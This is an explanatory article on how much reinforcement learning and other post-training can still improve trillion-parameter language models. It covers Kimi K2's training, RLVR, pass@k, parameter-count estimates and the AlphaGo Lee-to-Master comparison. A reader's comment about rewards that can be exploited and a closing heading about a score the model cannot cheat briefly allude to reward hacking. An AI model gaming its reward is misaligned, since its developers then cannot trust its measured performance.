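# How much intelligence post-training can still add to trillion-parameter language models

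## What pretraining, post-training and a trillion parameters mean

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token of a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. The network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, developers train the network to predict the next token of a very large body of text. Everything they do to it afterwards is post-training. A growing part of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Several companies now publish models with a trillion parameters or more. Researchers disagree about how much more intelligence post-training can add to models of that size, and whether the next large gains need bigger pretraining runs instead.

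### Making a base model

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is a good example because its developers documented both pretraining and post-training. *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025) describes pretraining on 15.5 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics and knowledge-heavy writing. At each position in a text, the network assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next, and the training loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. Raising the probability from 25% to 50% lowers the loss from 1.39 to 0.69. The training program calculates which way each weight should move to lower the loss, moves it slightly, and goes on to the next batch. With 67 million tokens in each batch, pretraining repeats this roughly 230,000 times.

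Pretraining produces a base model, which has only practiced continuing text. Given an exam question, it may answer or may produce more exam questions, since both are plausible continuations. The base and post-trained versions of Kimi K2 are both public, as Kimi-K2-Base and Kimi-K2-Instruct, so outsiders can run them and see what post-training changed.

The limited supply of good human text is one reason for the interest in post-training. The Kimi Team got more use out of its supply by having a language model rewrite passages in other styles and from other angles. In a trial on an early version of K2, training on the original text ten times gave 23.8% accuracy on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, while training once on each of ten rewordings gave 28.9%. The pretraining data of a current model may therefore contain text that another model wrote.

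### What post-training does to it

Post-training usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. The model still trains to predict the next token, but the text now consists of requests followed by good responses, so it learns to answer requests. An earlier Kimi model and several in-house specialist models wrote many of the candidate responses for K2, and human or model judges then filtered them. When a specialist is better in its field than the model being trained, this amounts to distillation, which means training on the outputs of a stronger model or of the same model given more time to think.

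To teach its model to use software tools, the Kimi Team gathered more than 3,000 real tools, generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, and simulated sessions between users and assistants. A judge model graded each session against written criteria, and only those that passed went into the training set.

In reinforcement learning, the model learns from its own attempts instead of worked examples. Each attempt is scored, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. When an automatic check supplies the score, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). For example, a program can compare the answer to a mathematics problem with the known one, or run code against tests. For software engineering, the Kimi Team turned bug reports and code changes from GitHub into tasks with runnable tests, on infrastructure that supports more than 10,000 isolated test environments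 at once. Creative writing and open-ended questions have no such check, so K2 compared pairs of its own answers against a list of criteria, and RLVR was only part of its reinforcement learning.

### One step of RLVR

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical step in enough detail to follow. Its main experiments used a model with 8 billion parameters, far fewer than a trillion, but the procedure is basically the same at any size.

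The program draws 48 mathematics problems, and the model makes 16 separate attempts at each, 768 in all. An attempt may run to 12,288 tokens of reasoning and another 2,048 for the written solution. A checker then gives each attempt a reward. Take one problem, and suppose that 4 of the 16 attempts reach the right answer, with a reward of 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The average reward is 0.25. Each attempt's advantage is its own reward minus that average:

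A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_16) / 16

The four correct attempts get an advantage of +0.75 and the twelve wrong ones get −0.25. Many versions of the algorithm also divide these advantages by their spread, either across the attempts at one problem or across the whole batch. The update then raises the probability of the tokens in the correct attempts and lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong ones. In the basic version, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a correct attempt spends a thousand tokens on an approach that fails, the update reinforces those tokens too. The difference between useful and useless steps shows up only over many attempts.

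The machines that generate attempts use slightly older weights than the machines that compute the update. The algorithm corrects for this by weighting each token by the ratio of its newer probability to its older one, and it limits the ratio so that one batch cannot change the model too much. The longest run on the 8-billion-parameter model had about 7,400 steps.

In RLVR, a model learns directly only from problems it already solves some of the time. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, or all 16 succeed, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. Khatri and colleagues filter such problems out of the update, and the Kimi Team chose problems of moderate difficulty for K2.

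### One attempt and many

How often is "some of the time"? Two measures are in common use. Pass@1 is the share of problems that a model solves in one attempt, and pass@k is the share that it solves in at least one of k attempts. If a model solves a given problem with probability p on each independent attempt, it fails k times running with probability (1−p)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1−p)^k

The score for a whole test is the average of this probability over its problems. More attempts help only if p is above zero. When p is 1%, for example, going from one attempt to 100 raises the chance of at least one success from 1% to 63%.

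Pass@1 and pass@64 can move in opposite directions. If a base model solves each of 100 problems with probability 10%, its pass@1 is 10% and its pass@64 is above 99%. If training then makes it solve 50 of the problems every time and the other 50 never, pass@1 rises to 50% and pass@64 falls to 50%. Whether the model has become more intelligent depends on what one wants from it. It is now much more useful to someone who needs a single reliable answer, but less useful to someone who can sample many answers and check them easily.

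Pass@k also overstates the ability of models that guess. On a multiple-choice test with four options, random answers give a pass@16 of 99%. A high pass@k is good evidence of ability only when a correct guess is unlikely, as with a long program or a checked proof.

### Four meanings of "adding intelligence"

Part of the disagreement about post-training comes from the word "intelligence", which in this debate covers at least four kinds of gain.

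The simplest way post-training can add intelligence is by improving a model's answers without lengthening its reasoning. Pass@1 with a fixed token limit measures this improvement, and users notice it immediately.

A model can also learn to use longer reasoning well. Many models go wrong or repeat themselves when they reason at length, and training can teach them to check a result, or to drop a bad approach and start again. Khatri and colleagues trained with reasoning limits of both 12,288 and 32,768 tokens, partly for this reason. These gains make every answer more expensive, because the model generates more tokens. A before-and-after comparison that lets the trained model write ten times as much mixes the effect of training with the effect of inference compute, the computation spent on answering.

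Solving problems that the base model never solves is a much stronger claim. The usual test compares pass@k before and after training at a large k, so "never" only means "not in k attempts". A problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts will go unsolved in 97% of trials of 256 attempts each.

Improvement can also be measured on tasks outside the training, where the significance of a result depends on how much the test differs from the training. Khatri and colleagues tested on 1,000 problems held back from the collection they trained on, and on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Both are fair tests of whether the model merely memorised answers, but they can't show that practice in mathematics makes a model better at drafting a contract.

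### Total and active parameters

"A trillion parameters" is ambiguous too, because most of the largest open models are mixture-of-experts models, which use only a small fraction of their parameters for each token. Some of their large layers are replaced by many smaller blocks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. K2 has 384 experts in each such layer and activates 8 of them, plus one that is always on. It has 1.04 trillion total parameters and 32.6 billion active parameters, the ones used to process any one token, which are about 3% of the total.

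The computation per token, in training and in use, depends on the active parameter count, while the memory needed to hold the model depends on the total. Factual knowledge also seems to depend on the total. When Li (2026) tested many models on obscure facts in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, total parameters explained 67% of the variation among mixture-of-experts models and active parameters explained 41%. Extra experts also improve prediction in general, though with limits. In small-scale experiments, the Kimi Team found that a model with 8 times as many experts as it activates needed 1.69 times as much computation to reach a given loss as a model with 48 times as many.

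Open models of about a trillion total parameters mostly resemble K2 in this. The French developer Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, after three more weeks of reinforcement learning on the version it had previewed. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reported 49 billion active parameters at the preview; Raschka, in *Percent Active Parameters per Token*, lists 52 billion for the released model, a difference too small to matter here. Kimi (2026) announced that Kimi K3, a larger successor to K2, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates 16 of 896 experts. Kimi's model card lists 104 billion active parameters, the highest count among the 94 models in Raschka's table.

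### How large the closed models are

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish parameter counts for their leading models, so the figures in circulation are estimates of uneven quality. xAI is a partial exception. According to Alan D. Thompson, who publishes his own size estimates, xAI's chief executive said in November 2025 that Grok-3 and Grok-4 are based on a 3-trillion-parameter model and that Grok-5 has 6 trillion parameters.

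One way to estimate a model's size is from its price and speed, since a bigger model costs more to run. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* used this method to put OpenAI's GPT-4o at around 200 billion total parameters, though that figure could easily be off by a factor of two, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at around 400 billion. Li instead estimates size from how many obscure facts a model can recall, because facts that cannot be deduced have to be stored in the weights. Li calibrated this method using 1,400 questions on 93 open models of known size. Its 90% interval runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it, so a model estimated at 3 trillion parameters could plausibly have anywhere from 1 trillion to 9 trillion. Refusals to answer lower the estimate.

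The largest estimates of model size are inferred from hardware. In *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov reasons that a chip has to read weights from memory for every token it generates, so a company that wants fast answers can spread a model over only a few racks of chips. Two of Nvidia's GB200 racks, with half their memory given to weights at half a byte each, hold about 27 trillion parameters. Nesov narrows this figure using the computation available for pretraining, and estimates about 10 trillion total and 1.3 trillion active parameters for the largest models of 2026, probably including Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. A comment on *My picture of the present in AI*, another forum post, gives 1.2 trillion active and 5 to 10 trillion total for the same class of model. The two estimates agree because both infer what a sensible company would build with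 the machines it has, without measuring any model, so they hardly count as independent evidence.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 1.04 trillion | 32.6 billion | Disclosed |
| Mistral Large 4 | 1 trillion | 49 or 52 billion | Total disclosed; active from Franzen and Raschka |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | Disclosed |
| Grok-4 | 3 trillion | – | Chief executive's statement, via Thompson |
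| Claude Opus 4 | 3 trillion | – | Inferred from hardware, forum comment |
| GPT-5 | 0.3 to 0.9 trillion | – | Inferred from hardware, forum comment |
| Claude Mythos class | 5 to 10 trillion | 1.2 to 1.3 trillion | Inferred from hardware and compute, Nesov and forum comment |

### Why the reading matters

A "trillion-parameter model" can mean one like Kimi K2 or one like the supposed Claude Mythos 5, which would have about forty times as many active parameters. K2's pretraining took around 3 × 10^24 operations, by the usual rule of about six operations per active parameter per token. Nesov assumes 1.3 × 10^27 for pretraining the largest models of 2026, over 400 times as much.

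Arguments about post-training depend on whether "a trillion parameters" means total or active parameters. Suppose someone claims that a trillion-parameter model has little left to gain without more pretraining. More pretraining would be an ordinary step if the trillion is a total, since larger models already exist, but if it is an active count, the step would require a larger run than any yet known. Nesov expects the next big step, around 2028, to take about 15 times the computation of the 2026 one. A higher active count also makes reinforcement learning take more computation, because the computation for each attempt the model generates is proportional to its active parameters, and longer attempts take more still. Outsiders can compare a base model with its post-trained version only where the developer releases both, and none of the open models in Raschka's table comes near a trillion active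 parameters. Conclusions about models of that size are therefore extrapolated from smaller ones or rest on what companies choose to report.

### Four views

There are four views in the debate, and more than one can be right because they partly concern different kinds of gain. The most optimistic is that reinforcement learning can still add a lot, as it did for DeepMind's Go program between the AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master versions. The second is that pretraining limits what a model can do, and post-training mainly makes it do reliably what its base model could already do occasionally. The third, which comes from economics, is that reinforcement learning works, but each further gain will need so much more computation that the method will soon be too expensive. The fourth is that the gains are real but limited to the trained tasks, mainly mathematics and code, where a program can check the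 answer.

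## What changed from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master, and what it gained

The optimistic view takes its main example from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, each trying to surround more territory. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, built a series of Go programs under the name AlphaGo. In March 2016 AlphaGo Lee beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, by four games to one. In January 2017 its successor, AlphaGo Master, played 60 online games against top professionals and won them all. Reinforcement learning accounted for much of the improvement, but DeepMind also replaced the neural network and the search method between the two versions, and its experiments don't fully separate the effects of these changes.

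### The two programs

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes both programs and introduces a third, AlphaGo Zero. AlphaGo Lee had two neural networks. Its policy network took a board position and gave a probability for each possible next move, and its value network estimated who would win. Each network had 12 convolutional layers, which compute the values at each point of the board from the points next to it. Each layer had 256 planes, or grids of numbers the size of the board.

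The networks guided a tree search, in which the program looks ahead through possible moves and replies before it plays. The policy network narrowed the search to plausible moves, and the value network evaluated the positions the search reached. The program also evaluated positions with rollouts, which are fast simulated games played to the end. The program ran on 48 TPUs, Google's own chips for neural networks.

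AlphaGo Lee's policy network learned to predict the moves of human experts, and reinforcement learning then refined it. Its value network learned to predict the winners of fast games that the full program, including search, played against itself. DeepMind repeated this self-play and value-network training several times. AlphaGo Fan, the 2015 version that beat the European champion Fan Hui, had a value network trained on games that the policy network played without search.

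AlphaGo Master had a single network with two outputs, one for moves and one for the winner. The network was residual, meaning that each block of two layers adds its result to its input, which makes much deeper networks trainable. Master used the same network design, learning algorithm and basic search as AlphaGo Zero. It kept the rollouts and handcrafted features from Lee, the latter being inputs that describe a position using human knowledge of Go. Its training also began with human games, whereas Zero started from random weights and used no human games. Master ran on one machine with 4 TPUs.

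| Program | Network | Start of training | Hardware in play | Elo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Fan | Separate policy and value | Human games | 176 GPUs | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Separate, 12 layers each | Human games | 48 TPUs | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | Combined, residual | Human games | 4 TPUs | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days | Combined, residual, 40 blocks | Random weights | 4 TPUs | 5,185 |

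### The self-play loop

Master and Zero learned through a loop that works because a network plays better with search than without it. The details below describe Zero.

The network receives a position and returns move probabilities p and a value v, its estimate of who will win. The program then runs 1,600 simulations from that position, which takes about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation walks down the tree of possible moves, at every step taking the move with the highest sum of two numbers. One is Q, the average value of the positions that earlier simulations reached through that move. The other is a bonus for moves that the network likes and the search has neglected:

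U = c × P × √(visits to the position) / (1 + visits to the move)

Here P is the network's probability for the move and c is a constant. When a simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages along the path. The search mostly follows P at first, then shifts toward moves with good average results.

After the simulations finish, the program counts how often they chose each move. Suppose the network gave move A a probability of 60% and move B 10%, but the positions after A kept turning out badly, so 1,000 of the 1,600 simulations went through B. The search probabilities, which Silver and colleagues write as π, then give B 62.5%. For the first 30 moves of a game, the program picks moves in proportion to π for variety, and after that it plays the most visited move. A little random noise at the root of the search gives every move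 some chance of being tried.

When the game ends, the rules determine the winner, z, which is +1 or −1 from the point of view of the player to move. Training adjusts the network to reduce

(z − v)² − Σ π log p

plus a small penalty on large weights. The first term pulls the value towards the actual result and the second pulls the move probabilities towards those of the search. In the example, the network would learn to think of B sooner the next time it met a similar position.

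After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the best one so far. If it wins more than 55% of them, it replaces the old one and generates the next 25,000 games. Its search starts from better guesses and finds better moves, which become the next training targets.

The main difference from Lee is that Master's policy network learns to imitate the search's choices. Lee's value network already learned from games played with search. In Master, the search also corrects the policy network's move probabilities at every position of every game, which provides far more information than a single reward for winning.

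### How much stronger Master was

Silver and colleagues rated the programs in a tournament with five seconds of thinking time per move. Master came out at 4,858 Elo and Lee at 3,739, a gap of 1,119 points. Under the usual Elo formula, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

which for 1,119 points is about 99.8%. Lee would win roughly one game in 630. (The formula in the paper has the exponential function in place of the power of ten and would give only 94%, but it doesn't fit the statement in the same paper that 200 points mean a 75% chance of winning. The power of ten does.)

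The rating gap between AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master comes from games between related programs, which can exaggerate differences in strength. Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in the calculation because AlphaGo's ratings would otherwise have been unrealistically high. Those matches link the ratings of AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Lee to the human scale. Master's rating isn't directly linked in this way, and its 60 straight wins show only that it was much stronger than the people it played.

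Go players also measure strength in handicap stones, the number of stones that the weaker player may place before the game starts. David Silver, the project's lead researcher, said at a summit in Wuzhen, China, in May 2017 that Master was three stones stronger than Lee, and Lee three stones stronger than Fan, according to Andy Okun's report *New version of AlphaGo self-trained and much more efficient* (2017). Silver warned that a program that is three stones stronger than another program is not necessarily three stones stronger against people. Professionals at the summit suspected that AlphaGo plays slackly when ahead, so that a version with a three-stone start gives its opponent plenty of chances to catch up.

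Stones and Elo don't convert into each other well either. The step from Fan to Lee was 595 Elo points and the step from Lee to Master was 1,119, yet Silver put both at three stones. Elo depends only on how often a player wins, so a player who always wins by half a point can have a very high rating. In *AlphaZero paper published in journal Science*, on the Go forum Life in 19x19, Uberdude (2018) compared the conversion to turning apples into volts. His example was the open-source program Leela Zero, which beat a professional decisively in even games and when giving her two stones, but then lost easily when giving her three.

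### A new network or better training

When Silver spoke in Wuzhen, the change of network was not yet widely known. In *DeepMind reveals latest AlphaGo's shocking strength graph*, a forum thread pookpooi started about the talk, another member, Kirby, suggested that the jump came from more self-play or from the new practice of training the policy network on self-play games. Neither explanation involved a different architecture. The Nature paper added architecture as a possible explanation in October and included an experiment to measure its effect.

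Silver and colleagues trained four network designs on the same data, the last 2 million self-play games from a three-day run of AlphaGo Zero. Each design used either plain convolutional layers, as in Lee, or residual ones, as in Zero, and either separate policy and value networks or a combined one. Each then played with Zero's search at five seconds a move. Switching from plain to residual layers added over 600 Elo, and combining the policy and value networks added around 600 more. The total gain of about 1,200 points is slightly more than the gap between Lee and Master.

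These figures can't simply be subtracted from the gap to find what the new learning method contributed, and doing so would give a negative number. All four networks learned from games that Zero had generated, so the one with Lee's architecture trained on far better games than AlphaGo Lee had. The experiment held the quality of the training games constant, whereas the new loop improves it. All four networks also used Zero's search instead of Lee's, which relied on rollouts and ran on much more hardware. Because the data were fixed, no network could improve the games it learned from. In the real loop, a better architecture produces better games, which train it further, so the effects of the architecture and the learning method multiply.

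The paper doesn't report results for Lee's architecture trained with the full loop, or for Master's architecture trained by Lee's old method, so we can't separate the effect of the architecture from that of the training method.

The new networks were also larger, though not by much. Silver and colleagues give no parameter counts, but the layer sizes allow an estimate. A full convolutional layer computes each of 256 output planes from a 3-by-3 patch of all 256 input planes, which takes

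3 × 3 × 256 × 256 = 589,824 weights

Lee had two networks of 12 layers each, with 24 layers and about 14 million weights in total. Zero's smaller, 20-block network has an input layer and 19 residual blocks of two layers each, for 38 full layers and about 22 million weights. Its larger, 40-block network has 78 full layers and about 46 million weights.

| Design | Full layers | Approximate weights |
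|---|---|---|
| Plain, combined | 12 | 7 million |
| Plain, separate (AlphaGo Lee) | 24 | 14 million |
| Residual, combined, 20 blocks | 38 | 22 million |
| Residual, separate, 20 blocks each | 76 | 45 million |
| Residual, combined, 40 blocks | 78 | 46 million |

These estimates leave out the output layers, which add less than half a million weights to a combined network. They also overstate the plain networks by up to a million weights because their first layer has fewer input planes. Master had about 1.6 or 3.2 times as many weights as Lee, depending on its depth, which Silver and colleagues do not state.

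In the experiment with four networks, replacing plain layers with residual ones also tripled the number of weights, so some of the 600 Elo gained may come from the larger size. Combining the policy and value networks halved the number of weights and still added about 600 Elo. Silver and colleagues attribute this gain partly to speed, since one evaluation now replaces two, but mainly to the shared layers having to serve both purposes, which keeps them from fitting either too narrowly.

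### The same network with human games and with self-play

The same paper includes a cleaner test of the training itself. Silver and colleagues trained one copy of the 20-block architecture to predict human moves, using games from the online server KGS, and another by self-play from random weights. The human-trained copy was stronger at first, but the self-play copy was beating it within 24 hours.

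After three days, the human-trained network still predicted professional moves better, with 54.3% correct against the self-play network's 49.0%. But the self-play network was better at predicting who would win those games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (One sentence in the paper states that the human-trained network was better at this too, but the paper's own table of errors contradicts it.) Despite predicting human moves better, the human-trained network was the weaker player, so self-play had found moves that a network doesn't learn from human games.

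This is good evidence that changing the training can greatly improve a fixed architecture. It doesn't measure the step from Lee to Master, though, because both programs used human games and self-play. The comparison also somewhat favours self-play. The KGS games were by amateurs, and stronger human games might have narrowed the difference. The human-trained network also learned only from the one move a person had chosen in each position, while the self-play network learned from the search's full spread of probabilities.

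Training and the network both mattered a great deal, but DeepMind's experiments don't show how much each contributed. DeepMind had to train new weights for Master because further training can't turn two shallow networks into one deep one, so Master was not just AlphaGo Lee with more reinforcement learning. Zero's three-day run shows more clearly what reinforcement learning can do with a fixed design: the 20-block network overtook Lee after 36 hours and, after 72, beat it by 100 games to 0 under the time limits of the Seoul match. But that run started from random play, and early progress from there is weak evidence of how much a system that is already strong can still gain.

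### What search contributes

Search also adds to playing strength directly, at every move. Silver and colleagues entered the fully trained 40-block network in their tournament without search, so it played its most probable move. It reached 3,055 Elo, while the same network with five seconds of search per move reached 5,185. The difference of 2,130 points is nearly twice the gap between Lee and Master.

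Extra hardware or thinking time cannot explain Master's lead over Lee, since Master used 4 TPUs to Lee's 48 and had the same five seconds per move. Master still needed search, however. Even after 29 million games of training to imitate its own search, Zero's network had learned much, but not all, of what the search could find. Without search, the network was rated 3,055 Elo, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, which searched with 176 GPUs. By the Elo formula, the network alone would score about 37% against Fan.

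Imitating a search seems to be an efficient way to learn Go, but not the only one. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) reports that QZero learned from self-play with a model-free method, which does not use a model of the game to plan ahead. Starting without human data, it reached a level comparable to AlphaGo's after five months on 7 GPUs.

### Where the 2017 accounts disagree

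Accounts of Master's training and hardware differ. Okun's report of Silver's talk says the program that played Ke Jie trained "entirely" on self-play games from earlier versions, had two networks, and ran on a single TPU. The Nature paper says Master started from human games, had one combined network, and ran on 4 TPUs. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, agree with the paper on the human games and the 4 TPUs. They also identify Master as the version that beat Ke Jie, so the accounts probably don't differ because they describe different versions.

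The paper is the better source because it is a detailed account by the people who built the program. Okun also reported that Master needed a tenth of Lee's computation, which is much closer to the ratio of 4 TPUs to 48 than to the ratio of one to 48. The sources may conflict less about training than they appear to. Hassabis and Silver (2017), in *AlphaGo's next move*, wrote that AlphaGo had become "its own teacher" since the Lee Sedol match, playing millions of games against itself. A program can begin with human games and still get nearly all its later data from self-play. However, the correct example of learning without human data is Zero rather than Master.

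### Play after Master

AlphaGo Zero, after 40 days of training with the 40-block network, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Its 327-point rating lead predicts a win rate of about 87%, which is close to the match result. Human games were therefore not necessary to reach or pass Master's level. It is harder to say whether human games held Master back, because Zero may also have had a larger network or a longer run. Uberdude estimated from DeepMind's graphs that the three-day version of Zero was rated around 4,350 Elo, some 500 points below Master.

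DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after the Ke Jie match, and other developers took over the method. The strongest public program today is KataGo, by David Wu. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) reports that KataGo kept the cycle of search and imitation but used about a fiftieth of the computation of similar projects. In 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, it surpassed ELF OpenGo, a replication of DeepMind's work trained on thousands of GPUs for two weeks. Here too, better design and more training both added strength, and some of the improvement came from knowledge of Go. In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu explains that information needed many layers to cross the board in DeepMind's design, and that letting a single layer summarise the whole board made the network much stronger.

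KataGo then trained for much longer. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) reports that the 2019 version took the equivalent of 513 days on one V100 graphics processor, and that later, stronger networks took over 15,000, about 30 times as much. Volunteers have since continued the training on their own computers. They had contributed 59.7 million games by April 2024, according to the KataGo project's site, which was still posting updates in September 2026. The project rates its networks by playing them against each other, and cautions that this may slightly inflate the ratings.

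Long training has not removed every weakness. Wu describes positions in which KataGo misjudges whether a group of stones that loops back on itself can survive. Such groups are rare in self-play, so the network applies rules of thumb from ordinary groups. Adding hand-made examples to the training data corrected the vast majority of the known errors, but Wu considers the underlying problem unsolved. KataGo may have little left to learn about ordinary positions. The Go teacher Nate Morse, in an interview with Frank Lantz, estimated that it is within one stone, or about 14 points, of perfect play. He bases this on how narrowly the top programs beat each other, but their games would also be close if they shared weaknesses.

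In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world number one, played a formal match against KataGo with a two-stone handicap and won by two games to one. He resigned the first game on July 17, won the second by 4.5 points on July 19, and won the third by 11.5 points on July 21 (International Business Times Australia, *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1*). The two stones were worth about 18.5 points at the start (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026), so KataGo made up only about 7 points in the last game.

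The conditions helped Shin. He had five hours a game plus 30-second overtime, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing during his turns, according to Yangcheng Evening News' *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026). KataGo ran on four RTX 3090 graphics cards, which date from 2020. Morse told Lantz that the organisers had also toned down the settings that make KataGo play more aggressively when it gives a handicap. Morse also said that FineArt, another strong program, wins around 90% of casual games at a minute a move when it gives professionals two stones.

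Shin's practice games are probably a better guide to the gap between him and KataGo than three match games. He told Kyunghyang Shinmun, in *알파고 이후 10년…‘인류 최강’ 신진서, AI와 ‘반상의 대결’*, that before the invitation he had never lost to KataGo with three stones and never won with two. He began to win with two only after preparing specifically for the match. That puts the best human between two and three stones behind a program with years more training than Master had. The gap is surprisingly small if Master was already three stones stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had itself beaten the champion of its day. Part of the explanation is that human players have improved by studying with these programs. A larger part is probably the problem Silver warned about, that a lead in stones between two programs may not carry over to games against humans.

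## The view that reinforcement learning has much left to add

Learning from winning can take a network past human level, while imitation only makes it resemble people more closely. DeepMind's self-play Go network, for example, beat a copy trained on human games. Optimists about post-training think language models are in much the same position, and that a large model trained mostly on human text may be about where AlphaGo Lee was in 2016, with a lot of its eventual strength still to come from reinforcement learning.

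A language model trained to imitate human text may already surpass any one person, because it learns from millions of writers and can combine their knowledge of fields such as medicine and law. But pretraining doesn't directly reward a correct proof over a plausible mistake, because predicting a mistake that is common in the text also lowers the loss.

### From AlphaGo to language models

In *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, a collection of short posts on the forum LessWrong, Hoogland describes a pattern in which AI systems first learn from human examples and reinforcement learning then takes them further. AlphaGo began with human games, and then AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned entirely by self-play, overtook it. Agents trained on recordings of people playing the video game Minecraft did fairly well, and then DreamerV3 learned to obtain diamonds in the game without human examples.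 Theorem provers learned from human proofs until AlphaProof, which used AlphaZero's method, reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, an annual contest for school students. Hoogland's last example is language models, and he leaves it unfinished: "First, you pretrain a language model on all human data. Then..."

One reader replied that the contrast is too sharp, since AlphaGo also learned from self-play and AlphaProof trained on problems that people had written. Another pointed out that AlphaZero could generate huge amounts of data and had a reward that was almost impossible to exploit, which is rare outside games.

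Hoogland compares AlphaGo with AlphaZero, but the step from AlphaGo Lee to AlphaGo Master is a closer parallel. Master started from human data and then improved by reinforcement learning, as a post-trained language model does. The parallel doesn't show how far along today's models are, though. Lee had already been through several rounds of self-play, and current language models have also had a good deal of reinforcement learning, so they could be nearer to Master than to Lee.

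Supporters also note that models about the size of DeepSeek-V3, an open model with 671 billion total and 37 billion active parameters, have reached the olympiad's gold-medal standard after RLVR. Some conclude that RLVR can produce superhuman skill in whatever narrow field it covers, and they expect more from models with 1 to 4 trillion active parameters, roughly 30 to 100 times as many as DeepSeek-V3. A gold medal is weak evidence of superhuman skill, since about one contestant in twelve wins one, and the expectation about larger models is an extrapolation.

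A stronger version of this view describes current models as reinforcement learners that merely started out as text predictors. If that is right, the skill of the best programmers should no more limit the models' coding than the skill of the best Go professionals limited AlphaGo. This description is hard to assess because developers of closed models rarely disclose how they divide computation between pretraining and reinforcement learning. Pretraining also gives feedback at every token, while an attempt in reinforcement learning may run to thousands of tokens before it receives one reward. Reinforcement learning could therefore use half of a model's training computation while most of the model's knowledge still came from pretraining.

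### Silver and Sutton's essay

The best-known statement of the optimistic view is *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, an April 2025 essay by David Silver, who worked on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. They argue that imitating humans "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" across many important subjects. They expect developers to run out of human data good enough to improve a strong model, if this hasn't already happened. Human data also lacks the theorems and inventions that nobody has come up with yet.

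Their alternative is data that the system generates by acting and observing what happens. The data has to improve as the system does, so they don't think a fixed recipe for writing synthetic examples will be enough. Their main example is AlphaProof, which started with about 100,000 formal proofs that mathematicians had written over many years, then generated about 100 million more by working with a program that checks proofs.

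Silver and Sutton also explain why reinforcement learning fell out of favour after its successes in games. The game-playing systems solved closed problems with one exactly defined reward, but most real problems are open-ended and have many vaguely defined goals. Language models could handle a wider range of tasks, and researchers largely switched to them. Silver and Sutton argue that the field then lost the ability of systems like AlphaZero to discover things for themselves. They want to combine that ability with the breadth of language models, and they think existing technology is a strong enough foundation if researchers choose the right algorithms.

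They also object to human-like reasoning because a model that learns to think from human text may pick up human errors. A model trained on the best thinking of 5,000 years ago, for example, might explain physical events by spirits, and it would need experiments, not more reasoning of the same kind, to find out that it was wrong.

The essay proposes a research programme more than it tests one. AlphaProof is strong evidence that a system can go well beyond its human examples by learning from experience it generates, but that evidence comes from formal mathematics, where a computer can check every step. Whether this can happen in other domains depends on how many of the conditions that helped AlphaGo also hold for language models.

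### Training on the results of long reasoning

AlphaGo Zero improved by learning to guess immediately the moves that its search had found slowly. A language model can do something similar. It makes many long attempts at a hard problem, and a checker keeps those that reach the right answer. The developer removes the dead ends from these solutions and trains the model, or its successor, on what remains. The new model should then reach such answers sooner, which leaves it more time for harder problems. Hoogland calls this amortization, meaning that the computation one model uses to find better answers produces training data for the next.

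If a model solves a problem in 5% of its attempts, it has about a 96% chance of at least one success in 64, so the checker can nearly always find a correct solution even though most attempts fail. This improves on the raw model, but it is weaker than Go search in one respect, because the checker only selects among attempts the model has already made and can't help when all of them fail.

If the loop works well, one purpose of an expensive reasoning model is to generate training data. A company might even keep its most expensive model private and release a cheaper one trained on its output.

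Post-training can pass on a skill with little data. DeepSeek trained smaller models on 800,000 samples from R1, its reasoning model from January 2025, and a version with 7 billion parameters beat OpenAI's GPT-4o on several hard mathematics tests. A reader of Hoogland's post estimated that the samples came to between 1 and 10 billion tokens, less than 0.1% of a typical pretraining set. But the small models were learning from a much stronger one, so the result doesn't show that a model can keep improving on its own output.

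Microsoft's rStar-Math came closer to a full loop. Over four rounds, a 7-billion-parameter model learned from step-by-step solutions found by tree search, though the first round used data from a larger DeepSeek model. Three other models in the project then learned from the 7-billion-parameter model's solutions without going through the rounds themselves, so their gains came from ordinary distillation.

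### A score that the model cannot cheat

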